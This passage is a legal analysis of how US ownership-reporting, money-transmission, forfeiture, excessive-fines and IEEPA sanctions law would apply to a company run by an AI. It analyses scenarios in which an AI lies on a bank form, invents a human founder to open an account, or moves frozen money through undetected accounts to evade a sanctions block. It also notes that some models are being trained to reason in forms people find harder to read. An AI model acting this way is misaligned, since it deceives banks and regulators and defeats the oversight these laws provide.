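- A human controls the company and uses AI to automate its registration.
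- A human registers the company but leaves all control to an AI.
- An AI registers and controls the company alone, perhaps because someone asked an open-source model to make money.

As long as a human is in control, that human is the beneficial owner, and the AI only changes how the paperwork is done. Knobel also treats a person who gives software fixed instructions, such as to buy gold below a certain price, as still in control. But the founder of a company that an AI really runs may have no influence over its decisions. Under a control test, that company has no beneficial owner. The law could count the founder as the beneficial owner, which would solve the problem for the example firm. That rule would not help if the AI had formed the company, because the person who typed the original request might own nothing.

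Knobel's solution is to count any human who benefits financially. This would catch most people who use AI to get rich, but it would miss the example firm's owner, who takes no dividends. Colombia's rule would work better here because it counts the right to receive dividends, which the owner has but doesn't use. Neither rule would identify anyone behind a company that has no human owner and spends all its profits on computing power.

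The puzzle matters less for US companies than it did. The Corporate Transparency Act originally required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. An interim rule exempted US companies in March 2025, and in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced a final rule that keeps the exemption. The final rule took effect on 14 August 2026, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must generally still report their foreign owners.

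The example firm therefore breaks no federal reporting rule by not filing a report, although Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that the matter may not be settled for domestic companies. The firm could also have complied with the old rule by truthfully naming its owner, since the statute, as Verrill (2024) quotes it, covers any individual who either exercises substantial control or owns at least 25%.

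### Money transmission, licences and tax

Section 1960 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code is more dangerous to an AI-run firm because it combines a weak intent requirement with broad forfeiture. Anyone who knowingly runs or owns an unlicensed money transmitting business faces up to five years in prison. The section covers a business that lacks a licence in a state that makes this a crime, "whether or not the defendant knew" that it needed one. It also covers a business that fails to register with FinCEN or knowingly moves criminal money.

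The definition of money transmitting centres on transferring funds "on behalf of the public", which a company does not do when it sells its own goods and pays its own bills. The example firm might do so if it ran an online marketplace, held buyers' payments for a week and then passed them on to independent sellers. Many states exempt some arrangements of this kind, but the exemptions differ, and an AI that added the service in fifty states overnight could easily miss a state where the firm was not exempt.

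Operating without other kinds of licence usually leads to a fine or an order to stop. It supports federal forfeiture only if it is also an offence on the federal list.

Unpaid tax is a simpler ground for seizure because it is a debt, which the IRS can collect without proving a crime. If the firm carelessly underpaid by $5 million, it would typically owe a 20% penalty, for a total of $6 million plus interest. The civil penalty for fraud is 75%, which would bring the total to $8.75 million plus interest. The firm would have more than $390 million left after paying either amount.

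| Violation | What the firm must have known | What the authorities could take |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to a bank | That the statement was false | The proceeds of the false statement |
| Money transmission without a state licence | That it was moving other people's money | All property involved in the offence |
| Another missing licence | Often nothing | Usually a fine |
| Unpaid tax | Nothing | The tax, interest and penalties |
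| No ownership report to FinCEN | Not applicable, because US companies are exempt | Nothing |

The first row is less certain than it looks. Under section 981 of the U.S. Code, the government can take only the proceeds of a false statement to a bank. The firm got an account from the bank, but the money in it came from customers who wanted the goods, so the proceeds may be close to zero. Prosecutors could reply that the firm could not have collected $400 million without a bank account, so it obtained all of the money indirectly through the lie. That argument is strained, but if a court accepted it, one false statement on a form could put the whole fortune at risk.

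Money transmission falls under the same broad forfeiture rule as money laundering. If the marketplace had its own account, the government could pursue that account and leave the rest of the firm's money alone. But a firm that ran everything through one account would face much the same risk as one that mixed lawful money with the proceeds of fraud.

### Whose intent counts

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act. Under the usual standards described in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a person acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, and wilfully if they also know that it is unlawful. American courts ordinarily attribute to a company the state of mind of its human employees and agents, as long as they were doing their jobs and meant at least partly to benefit the company.

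Suppose the AI writes on the bank form that the owner manages the business every day. The owner never saw the form, and no other human decided what to put on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the law's present approach as tracing whatever an AI does to a legal person, and through that person to humans. This works well enough for deciding who should pay for damage, but it works badly for a crime that requires knowledge, because tracing the form to the owner doesn't show that the owner knew what was on it.

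If nobody knew that the statement was false, there may have been no crime. That would also defeat civil forfeiture, which still requires an offence. The lack of intent could therefore protect an AI-run firm's money even when the firm appears to have broken the law.

Prosecutors could try to show wilful blindness, meaning that the owner deliberately avoided learning the truth. An owner who stays away out of laziness probably does not qualify, but one who throws away the bank's letters might. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device. The example firm's owner would be much harder to prosecute, because the owner has no job comparable to the driver's job of watching the road.

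A bolder approach would treat the AI's own reasoning as the company's knowledge. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre warn that the evidence would be in logs of millions or billions of documents, and that some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. But the logs might also help prosecutors. A log containing the sentence "the owner does not manage the business, but the bank will reject the form otherwise" would be better evidence than they usually have of what a human was thinking. Whether it would legally count as knowledge is unsettled. A Delaware draft bill would settle part of the question by presuming that an AI agent intends its acts.

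### What California's AB 316 settles

Civil courts have had less trouble with companies that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has since enacted a similar rule, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

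If the example firm's AI harmed a customer in California, the firm could not avoid liability by arguing that no human made the decision. It could still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban on this defense "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

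The statute does little to help anyone seize the firm's money. It removes a defence but doesn't create a claim, so a case would still need a plaintiff who alleges harm. Prosecutors would still have to prove the knowledge that a crime requires, and a state law cannot change the elements of a federal offence. It is also unclear from the statute whether a passive owner has "used" the AI that runs the company. A court might well find that someone who set up the system had used it, but that an heir who has never logged in had not.

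### Large forfeitures for small faults

The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines limits how much the government can take for a minor offence. Under *Bajakajian*, the 1998 case about undeclared cash at an airport, a forfeiture that punishes an offence must not be grossly disproportional to the gravity of that offence. The government in that case sought about seventy times the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines, which was $5,000.

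The Supreme Court applied the ban on excessive fines to the states in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). National Law Review's *Supreme Court Applies Excessive Fines Clause to States* recounts that Indiana had sought a $42,000 Land Rover from a man who had pleaded guilty to a drug offence. The Court has never squarely decided whether the ban also protects companies. Colorado's highest court held that it does, in a case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Excessive Fines Clause Applies to Corporations*. The company, a motel operator, had let its workers' compensation insurance lapse, which is the kind of violation an AI-run firm might commit.

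A pending case could change how courts weigh such faults. Alaska moved to take a pilot's $95,000 plane after troopers found a passenger's beer on board before a flight to a village that bans alcohol. The state's supreme court upheld the forfeiture. The plane was worth nine and a half times the maximum fine, according to McKenna's *The U.S. Supreme Court Will Decide How Courts Measure an Excessive Fine* (2026). In *Jouppi v. Alaska* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court is considering whether judges may assess the gravity of the offence only in the abstract or should look at what the particular defendant did. The justices "seemed deeply divided" at the argument on 1 December, according to NPR's *Supreme Court justices seem split over fine for a beer-carrying plane* (2026).

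The government would be able to take more from an AI-run firm that lied to a bank if courts judged the seriousness of the offense in the abstract rather than on the facts of the case. A false statement under section 1014 is very serious in the abstract, carrying up to 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine, but the firm's own false statement might be a name in the wrong box that cost the bank nothing.

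Even so, it would be hard to justify taking everything. The ordinary maximum fine for a company under section 1960 is $500,000, although it can rise to twice the gain or loss from the offence. Nine and a half times $500,000 is $4.75 million, and $400 million is 800 times. Courts do not apply a fixed multiple, and the limit is weaker in practice than it sounds. Pacific Legal Foundation's *From Austin to Pung* notes that *Bajakajian* is still the only case in which the Supreme Court has struck down a monetary penalty on this ground. But a forfeiture of 800 times the ordinary maximum fine for a paperwork offence would be an obvious candidate to be struck down too.

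The ban on excessive fines offers less protection against a temporary freeze, which is not yet a punishment. A firm might go out of business while waiting for the court to decide, even if the court then lets it keep nearly all its money.

### Using a minor offence as a pretext

Officials who worried about an AI might therefore look for a minor offence in order to stop it. The classic precedent is the case of Al Capone, whom federal prosecutors convicted of tax evasion in 1931 when they could not prove worse crimes. The practical case for doing the same to an AI-run firm is fairly strong. The offence would be real, the firm could have avoided it by following the rules, and Congress might take years to pass a law aimed at dangerous AI systems. Courts would probably not object either. A defendant who complains of selective prosecution generally has to show that prosecutors spared similar offenders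 and chose this one on a forbidden ground, such as race or religion, and being run by software is not a forbidden ground.

But the comparison with Capone is misleading, because prosecutors had good reason to think he was a violent criminal, whereas nobody suspects the example firm of any crime. A human-run company that made the same mistake on the same form might receive a letter asking it to correct the entry. Treating the AI-run firm differently would in effect apply a status-based trigger that no legislature has approved.

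The firm also could not predict what would keep it safe. If it corrected one error, investigators could look for another, so it would have less reason to spend money on compliance. The law professors Daniel Richman and William Stuntz argued in 2005 that Capone-style prosecutions send a muddled signal about which conduct the government is really punishing.

Federal prosecutors have recently moved away from this approach in digital-asset cases. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, announced that the department would not bring section 1960 charges in such cases over a missing licence or registration without clear evidence that the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. Fintech and Digital Assets' *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute* (2025) reports that Galeotti cited fair notice and called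 the law "technology neutral". Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year End Developments in Anti Money Laundering* (2026) quotes him as saying that prosecutors "are not regulators". An AI-run firm that dealt in ordinary dollars could not rely on this policy, and a later administration could withdraw it.

### How common a clean firm would be

The third step of the argument requires only that a firm has committed no violation that would let the authorities freeze or take most of its money. If it required a firm that had never broken any rule, the sceptic would be right that it describes almost nobody, because a company that has earned $400 million that way is probably very rare, whoever runs it. Firms that meet the weaker condition are probably common among those that sell their own goods, pay roughly the right tax and opened their accounts in a real person's name. They would be much rarer among firms that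 hold other people's money, and a firm whose AI invented a human founder to get its first bank account would struggle to qualify.

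## What US emergency sanctions law requires before property is blocked

A company that has broken no law faces little risk of forfeiture, but it could still lose the use of its money under sanctions law. The main US sanctions statute, IEEPA, lets the President block property without showing that anyone has committed a crime. But the threat the President is responding to must come at least substantially from abroad, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property. The example firm is therefore safe from IEEPA only if it has no foreign link.

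Congress meant IEEPA to be narrower than the law it grew out of. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a report for Congress, traces IEEPA to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In the 1930s Congress extended that wartime law to peacetime emergencies and to transactions inside the United States. In the 1970s congressional committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. In 1977 Congress confined the old law to wartime and gave the President a smaller set of peacetime powers under IEEPA. The Senate committee that considered the bill wrote that the bill would not grant authority to regulate "purely domestic economic transactions".

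### From a declared emergency to a frozen account

The President must first declare a national emergency over a particular threat. Section 1701 of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The President may use the powers only to deal with that threat, and must declare a new emergency to address a new one. For example, the emergency that President Biden declared in 2021 over the Russian government's activities could not justify freezing an AI-run firm that had no connection to Russia.

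The President must also report to Congress on what the threat is, why it comes from abroad and what the government will do about it. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, which the President can veto. These checks have been weak in practice. A House committee wrote in 1977 that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief", yet Casey and colleagues count 69 IEEPA emergencies by January 2024, with 39 of them still in effect. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979.

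Next, an executive order describes whose property the government may block. President George W. Bush's order after the September 11 attacks, for instance, covers people who support terrorism and people "otherwise associated" with designated terrorists. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then decides, often after consulting the State Department, that a particular person or company fits the description. This decision is called a designation, and no judge has to approve it.

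OFAC can block property on weaker evidence than a trial would require. In *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft* (Sentelle, 2003), the federal appeals court in Washington held that OFAC may rely on hearsay and intelligence reports. OFAC may also withhold classified evidence from the target, who has no right to cross-examine witnesses. It must normally give the target notice and a chance to reply in writing, but the notice can come after the freeze if an earlier warning would harm security or foreign policy.

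Once OFAC adds a company to its main sanctions list, banks and any other American person or business holding the company's property must block it and report it within ten business days, according to OFAC. Americans must also generally stop dealing with the company. For an AI-run firm, this could matter more than the frozen money, because an American cloud provider would have to stop serving the firm even if the firm could pay from an account abroad.

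Banks have good reason to freeze property when in doubt. IEEPA protects anyone who complies in good faith from being sued for doing so, but a bank that lets a prohibited payment through can owe a civil penalty of up to twice the payment or a fixed sum, whichever is larger. OFAC can impose the penalty even if the bank did not know it was breaking the rules.

The government can make exceptions through licences. A general licence permits a type of transaction for everyone who meets its terms, and a specific licence permits one applicant to carry out a particular transaction. OFAC could, for example, let a blocked AI-run firm pay its staff and lawyers but not its computing bill, which would stop the AI while sparing most of the people who depend on the company.

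A company can petition OFAC to be removed from the list. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) explains that OFAC has no deadline for a decision, and that the company can go to federal court if OFAC refuses. The court presumes that OFAC was right and considers only whether the refusal was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. In May 2026 OFAC removed 76 outdated entries, including dead people and scrapped ships, which suggests that it had not been checking the list very closely.

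### Blocking people who did nothing wrong

Most executive orders describe some kind of bad behaviour, such as supporting terrorism or hacking, but the statute doesn't require them to. The clearest recent example is *Vassiliades v. Blinken*, which Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in July 2025.

The 2021 order on Russia let the government block certain officials and company leaders, along with their spouses and adult children. In 2023 the State Department designated Christodoulos Vassiliades, a lawyer whom it accused of serving Russian oligarchs. It also designated his son Giorgos because of their family relationship, and his daughter Anna Maria because she had been a director of one of his companies. Both children said they had no part in the conduct that led the government to sanction their father, and they sued, arguing that IEEPA allows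 sanctions only against people who contribute to the threat.

Judge Kelly disagreed, because IEEPA requires only that the President use its powers "to deal with" the threat, which he called "a low bar". The government needs just a plausible purpose connected with the threat. It argued that blocking the children makes it harder for a sanctioned parent to hide assets with them, and may deter other parents. The judge accepted that this could be harsh, but found nothing in the statute that requires sanctions to be proportionate, effective or aimed at wrongdoers. He left open a separate claim, that the designations were arbitrary, until the government could produce its records. The siblings had asked for delisting in June 2023 and were still waiting for an answer two years later.

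Another judge of the same court had gone further in the government's favour that February. In *Htet v. Trump*, a case about the adult children of people sanctioned over Burma, the judge held that courts could not review the question at all, though a blocked person gets little help under either approach.

The rule about adult children is a status-based trigger because it depends on who someone is, not on what they did. By the same logic, a President who had declared a valid emergency over a foreign AI threat could probably write an order covering companies run by a particular AI system, whether or not they had misbehaved. But the example firm's main defence would be that its property involves no foreign interest, and the Vassiliades siblings did not make that argument about theirs.

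### What counts as a foreign interest

Section 1702 of the U.S. Code, titled *Presidential authorities*, gives the President the power to block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". A national can be a person or a company, and the text does not require the national to be hostile or to know about the sanctions.

The same clause also mentions "any property, subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but this phrase is a weak basis for claiming a separate power over all American property. That reading would make the words about foreign interests pointless, and until 2001 the phrase stood at the end of the paragraph, where it plainly limited the President's powers to people and property within US jurisdiction. Congress moved it in amendments that a House committee described as mostly clarifying and technical.

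Some lesser powers in section 1702 do not mention a foreign interest. During a valid emergency the President may restrict any transaction in foreign exchange and the import or export of currency and securities. The President could therefore stop the example firm from changing its dollars into euros, but the firm could still spend dollars at home.

Courts have read "interest" very broadly, mainly in two cases about American charities. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Somalia and many other places, while it investigated the charity. The Treasury did not designate the charity as a terrorist organisation until ten months later, when the freeze had already effectively shut down its operations.

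Property that an American corporation legally owns can be blocked if a foreigner has an interest in it. Easterbrook (2002), writing for the Seventh Circuit appeals court in *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill*, rejected a charity's argument that no foreigner could have an interest in its property because it was an American corporation and owned all of that property itself. The court agreed that the charity was American, since a company chartered in the United States remains a US citizen even if foreigners own its shares or, as here, fill two of the three seats on its board. But it focused on "how assets could be controlled and used, not on bare legal ownership". It reasoned that if Osama bin Laden had put his money in an Illinois trust with instructions to buy weapons for al-Qaeda, the money would have been just as dangerous even though an American bank legally owned it. Global Relief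 spent its money abroad for the benefit of non-citizens, which gave foreigners an interest in that money.

Foreigners could gain an interest in an AI-run firm's property in the same way, even if none of them owned the firm. If the example firm's AI decided to devote all the firm's profits to building schools in Kenya, the people who would benefit might, on the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, have an interest in the whole $400 million. Ordinary purchases from foreign suppliers should not have this effect, because the firm gets something in return and keeps its profits.

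The Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, argued more narrowly that a foreigner's interest must be one that a court would enforce. Judge Sentelle rejected this too, because the statute covers "any interest" and Congress had authorised the executive branch to define the statute's terms. OFAC defines an interest as "an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". The court found that evidence that the charity raised money for Hamas and received funds from Hamas officials was enough to give Hamas an interest in the charity's assets.

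Neither decision holds that a foreign interest is enough by itself to justify a freeze. Easterbrook wrote that a foreign beneficial interest does not automatically permit one, and he left open whether Global Relief had supported terrorism. Judge Richard Cudahy, who agreed with the result, warned that the link between property and a foreigner may be "tenuous". Both courts ruled soon after September 11, in cases about charities that the government accused of funding terrorists. Judges might be less willing to accept a broad reading of "interest" if the government used it against a company that sells garden furniture. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the same section does not authorize tariffs.

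### Adding foreign links to the example firm

We can see how much the foreign interest requirement limits blocking by adding foreign links to the example firm one at a time. Suppose the President has declared a valid emergency over a foreign AI threat and issued an order that covers the firm. We then need to determine only how much of the firm's property has a foreign interest in it.

| Variant of the example firm | Are the words about a foreign interest met? | Property within reach |
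|---|---|---|
| No foreign tie | No | None of the $400 million |
| A foreign customer is waiting for a $200 refund | Yes, for the refund | $200, or a separate account that holds customers' refunds |
| A foreign national owns 5% | Yes for the shares, arguably for the firm's cash | Shares worth about $20 million, and the cash only on a broad reading |
| A parent company in the Marshall Islands owns the firm | Yes | Probably all $400 million |
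| The AI runs on servers abroad | Not because of where they are, but a foreign hosting company has an interest in its fees | Payments to the hosting company and any deposit it holds |
| A foreign developer built the AI model | Only if the developer keeps rights in the model or is due fees | The licence and the fees |
| The firm has no owner | No | None of the $400 million |

The foreign customer clearly has an interest in the $200 refund, because OFAC's rules treat a debt as property. The government could argue that the customer also has an indirect interest in the account that will pay it, and the phrase "any nature whatsoever" gives that argument some support. But if a small refund could expose a whole account to blocking, almost any company with a customer abroad would meet the foreign-interest requirement. Under ordinary property law, a customer with an unpaid refund has a claim against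 the company but no share in its bank balance. The charity cases don't change this, because the firm does not hold its profits for the customer's benefit.

The 5% shareholder is a closer case. The shareholder has no title to the firm's cash but gains when the firm does well, which could count as an indirect interest. OFAC's practice suggests otherwise. Under the 50 Percent Rule in OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014), blocked persons who together own at least half of a company count as having an interest in all its property, so the company is blocked automatically even if it is not on any list. A blocked shareholder with 5% would lose the use of the shares and any dividends, while the firm could keep trading. But OFAC warns that it may still designate a company in which blocked persons have a significant minority stake, or which they control by other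 means.

The 50 Percent Rule applies to owners whom the government has already blocked, and most foreign owners are not blocked. It is still relevant to the Marshall Islands parent, because it shows that OFAC regards a majority owner's interest as extending to everything the company has. A Marshall Islands company is a foreign national even if its owner is the US citizen who used to own the example firm directly. The firm's lawyers might cite the Seventh Circuit's preference for substance over form to argue that an American really benefits from the money. That argument would probably fail, because the Seventh Circuit looked past legal ownership to find a foreign interest, and nothing in its opinion suggests that an actual foreign owner has no interest. Founders often choose offshore parents for tax or privacy reasons, so having one could be the easiest way for a real AI-run firm to fall within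 IEEPA by accident.

It is harder to establish a foreign interest in the firm's property through its servers or models, and courts do not seem to have ruled on either. A data centre's location does not give anyone an interest in its customers' profits. But if the firm rents servers from a foreign company, section 1702 lets the President prohibit bank payments in which that company has an interest. This might be enough for the government's purposes, because the firm would keep its $400 million but could not pay for the servers that run its AI, at least until it found an American supplier.

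If a foreign developer charges the firm 10% of its revenue for using a model, the developer has a claim to that share, and the government could block that money. A developer that gave the model away and kept no claim on what its users earn has no obvious interest in the firm's money. The government may also have trouble keeping a foreign-built model out of the country. IEEPA does not let the President restrict imports of "information or informational materials" in any format, and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, might count as information. This exception covers importing the model and would not obviously protect the firm's bank account.

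Foreign servers and models might do more to satisfy the other foreign condition, that the threat must come substantially from abroad. A President could plausibly claim that a model built by a foreign military laboratory poses such a threat. But a foreign threat does not create a foreign interest in property, so a wholly American firm that used the model would still have a good argument that its money could not be blocked.

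The firm remains an American company even if it has no owner, since lacking an American owner does not give it a foreign one. The company itself owns the money in its accounts, which distinguishes that money from the software in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). An appeals court held that the software was not property OFAC could block because nobody could control it.

### Blocking and vesting

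According to OFAC, a blocked company keeps title to its money, and its bank must be able to pay the funds out with interest if it later gets authority to release them. If the freeze was unlawful, the company can sue the government for compensation, as Judge Easterbrook pointed out to Global Relief.

Taking title requires vesting, which Congress deliberately left out of IEEPA in 1977. It added the power in October 2001, after Attorney General John Ashcroft asked for "the capacity for more than a freeze". The conditions are much stricter than those for blocking:

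- The United States must be engaged in armed hostilities, or a foreign country or foreign nationals must have attacked it.
- The property must belong to a foreign person, organisation or country.
- The President must determine that this owner planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attacks.

According to Casey and colleagues, presidents had apparently used the power to take title to property only once by early 2024. In March 2003, as the United States invaded Iraq, President Bush took title to $1.9 billion of Iraqi government money in American banks. The occupation authorities spent most of it on reconstruction and running Iraqi ministries. The government relied on forfeiture rather than this power even against al-Qaeda.

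Armed hostilities are not rare. In 2026 alone the United States captured Venezuela's president and fought a war with Iran. But a war would not expose the example firm to vesting, because the firm is American and has attacked nobody. The broad reading of "interest" would not change this, since vesting depends on who owns the property. A Marshall Islands parent would be a foreign person, but the President would still have to determine that it had helped an enemy.

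A company keeps title to its blocked property, but that may be little help if it needs the cash to keep running. A freeze can last as long as the emergency, and presidents have renewed the Iran emergency for more than four decades. When an emergency ends, Title 50 of the U.S. Code allows some blocks to continue if the President finds them necessary because of claims involving the foreign country or its nationals.

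A blocked firm can also make its position worse by violating the blocking order. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for a human, up to 20 years in prison. Chambers notes that the Justice Department can seek civil forfeiture of property involved in a violation. If an AI responded to a freeze by moving the firm's remaining money through accounts the banks had missed, prosecutors might have an offence to pursue even though the firm's earlier business was lawful.

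## Whether IEEPA could be stretched to a domestic AI-run firm

A President who wanted to freeze the example firm's $400 million under IEEPA would have to find a foreign element in a company that seems to have none. No President appears to have tried this with an AI-run firm. The argument would probably go like this:

1. A powerful autonomous AI is a threat that comes substantially from abroad.
2. Some foreigner has an interest in the property of almost any large firm.
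3. IEEPA lists blocking among the President's powers.
4. Courts defer to the President on national security.

IEEPA plainly does list blocking, and judges might well accept that the threat is foreign. The claim about foreign interests is much weaker.

### The argument and the objections to it

IEEPA covers threats that come in "substantial part" from abroad, and few AI systems are purely American. The example firm's model may have learned from text written all over the world, it may run on chips made in Taiwan, and copies of it could be operating in other countries. Even critics of IEEPA accept that such foreign links might be enough. In *Checking the President's Sanctions Powers*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, Boyle (2021) notes that any domestic threat serious enough to justify sanctions is likely to have some international component. Boyle therefore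 wants Congress to require that a threat come "in whole or primary part" from abroad.

The objection is that the danger does not come from these foreign elements. A robbery in Ohio does not become a foreign threat because the robber used an Austrian pistol. If officials fear the AI because of how it behaves, and Americans built it and run it in Virginia, the source of the threat is domestic. That seems the better reading of the statute, but a court might never reach the question. In the U.S. Supreme Court tariff case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government argued that judges cannot review a declaration of emergency, and the Court resolved the case without deciding whether that was correct.

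The government would also have to find a foreign interest in the firm's property. OFAC's definition of property covers "contracts of any nature whatsoever", including future and contingent interests. A firm that has earned $400 million has very likely made a contract with someone abroad, such as a warranty on a chair sold to a Canadian. But a warranty or an unpaid refund gives the customer no share in the firm's bank balance.

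The government might be able to freeze the firm's property before winning that argument. Since 2001 IEEPA has let it block property while it investigates, and Boyle points out that Congress set neither a standard of proof nor a time limit. OFAC has told courts that it needs a reasonable basis to suspect that the target meets the executive order's criteria. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that a mid-level official's signature was enough to block property this way. The Treasury's top lawyer once suggested discussing a six-month limit, but the department never adopted one. This power also covers only property with a foreign interest, but the firm might collapse before a judge decided whether its property had one.

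Boyle counted dozens of US citizens and organisations under IEEPA sanctions in 2021, and several executive orders, including one on malicious hacking, are not limited to foreigners. But the best-known American targets were people and charities the government accused of helping foreign terrorists. Americans can also invoke constitutional rights that most foreign targets cannot.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures, is the most useful of these to the example firm. Courts disagree about whether an IEEPA freeze is a seizure. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing an American charity's assets. A warrant normally requires probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime, and nobody suspects the example firm of one.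 A judge might instead accept probable cause to believe that the executive order covers the firm, but the government would then have to explain the foreign interest to the judge early on.

Judicial deference helps the government mainly on the facts. Courts give what Boyle calls "extreme deference" to OFAC's finding that a target meets the criteria for sanctions. They defer less on what a statute means, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges should not accept an agency's reading of an unclear law merely because it is reasonable. The Fifth Circuit took that approach to OFAC's definition of "property" in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett 2024). IEEPA does authorise the executive branch to define the statute's terms, and *Loper Bright* may leave some room for that, but the Fifth Circuit did not decide how much. So the government could expect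 deference on whether the AI is dangerous, but much less on whether a warranty is an interest in a bank account.

Courts have let presidents stretch IEEPA before. Each time the Export Administration Act lapsed, presidents used IEEPA to keep its export controls in force, once for seven years. Courts upheld this, in part because Congress had repeatedly accepted it. But exports are foreign trade by definition, so these cases give little support to a President who wants to freeze the assets of a firm that sells only to Americans.

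### What the tariff ruling changes

President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. He relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that those words do not authorise tariffs.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a tariff is a tax, and that the government could not name any statute in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax. IEEPA authorizes the President to take nine kinds of action, including to "investigate", "block" and "prohibit". Roberts described each as an action the President might take in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The example firm is not a foreign actor, and it need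 not engage in foreign commerce. The Court was only explaining why tariffs did not belong on the list, so the phrase is not a ruling on blocking. But a trial judge deciding whether IEEPA covers a wholly domestic firm would find the phrase hard to ignore.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear authorisation from Congress before it uses an extraordinary power of great economic and political significance. The Court had applied the doctrine in 2023 to stop the Biden administration from cancelling $430 billion in student debt. The three justices refused the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes, and Roberts quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

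The same three justices rejected the idea that a law about major problems must grant every major power that might help with them. This matters for AI because officials would be tempted to argue that IEEPA must cover an uncontrolled AI because it is the gravest threat imaginable.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Kagan paired its nine verbs with the eleven kinds of transaction that follow them, such as "transfer" and "withdrawal", and counted 99 possible powers. Apart from the disputed power to regulate importation, none of them raises revenue. Blocking a withdrawal is one of the 99, so on this reading IEEPA clearly covers that type of action. But Kagan also described all eleven kinds of transaction as involving foreign property.

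Jackson added that the committee reports from 1941 and 1977 show that Congress wanted a power to freeze property "where a foreign interest is involved". The reports strongly support blocking in general, but they give very little support for blocking the example firm.

In a dissent that Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought tariffs were a traditional way to regulate imports. He found it odd that a President could ban all Chinese goods but could not charge $1 to let them in. He also argued that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute and should not start, because Congress writes such laws broadly to give presidents flexibility.

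The government could not count on the votes of the three dissenters to uphold a freeze on a domestic AI-run firm. A President defending the freeze would quote Kavanaugh's dissent, but Kavanaugh read IEEPA generously because the case concerned foreign affairs, and he noted that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. Thomas, in a separate dissent, wrote that Congress can delegate power over foreign trade but cannot let the President make the rules under which people lose their life, liberty or property. An order freezing the money of an American company that trades only at home looks a lot like what Thomas would forbid.

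The ruling does not forbid blocking, which the statute lists by name. Stephan (2026), in *Learning Resources*, an essay published four days after the decision, treats the ruling as a defeat for an attempt to collect taxes that no other law allowed. Sanctions have continued, and in August 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced in *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* that OFAC had sanctioned Autistici Inventati, an Italian supplier of digital tools. But that target was foreign, and freezing a domestic firm would be a new use of the statute.

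The three justices might not treat such a freeze as a major question, since the example firm's $400 million is less than a thousandth of the student debt at stake in 2023. But they also consider how much power the government is claiming. If a Canadian's warranty is enough to allow a freeze, the President could freeze almost any large company in the country.

Gorsuch's opinion discusses four clues to whether Congress has clearly granted a power. The statute's language would favor the government, because "block" is a very direct verb. The government could also show that OFAC has long defined property broadly. Novelty would count against it, because no President seems to have blocked a company whose only foreign connection was everyday trade. The fourth clue is whether the decision suits the official's expertise. National security is the President's job, but OFAC has no special skill in judging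 whether an AI system is dangerous.

### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

OFAC has already tried to sanction software that runs without human help. In August 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs for hiding where cryptocurrency comes from. A user could deposit 100 Ether and later use a secret key to withdraw the same amount to a different account. If thousands of people used the same pool, outsiders could not easily match deposits with withdrawals. Users included North Korean hackers laundering stolen money and ordinary people who wanted privacy, such as one who was donating to Ukraine and feared Russian hackers.

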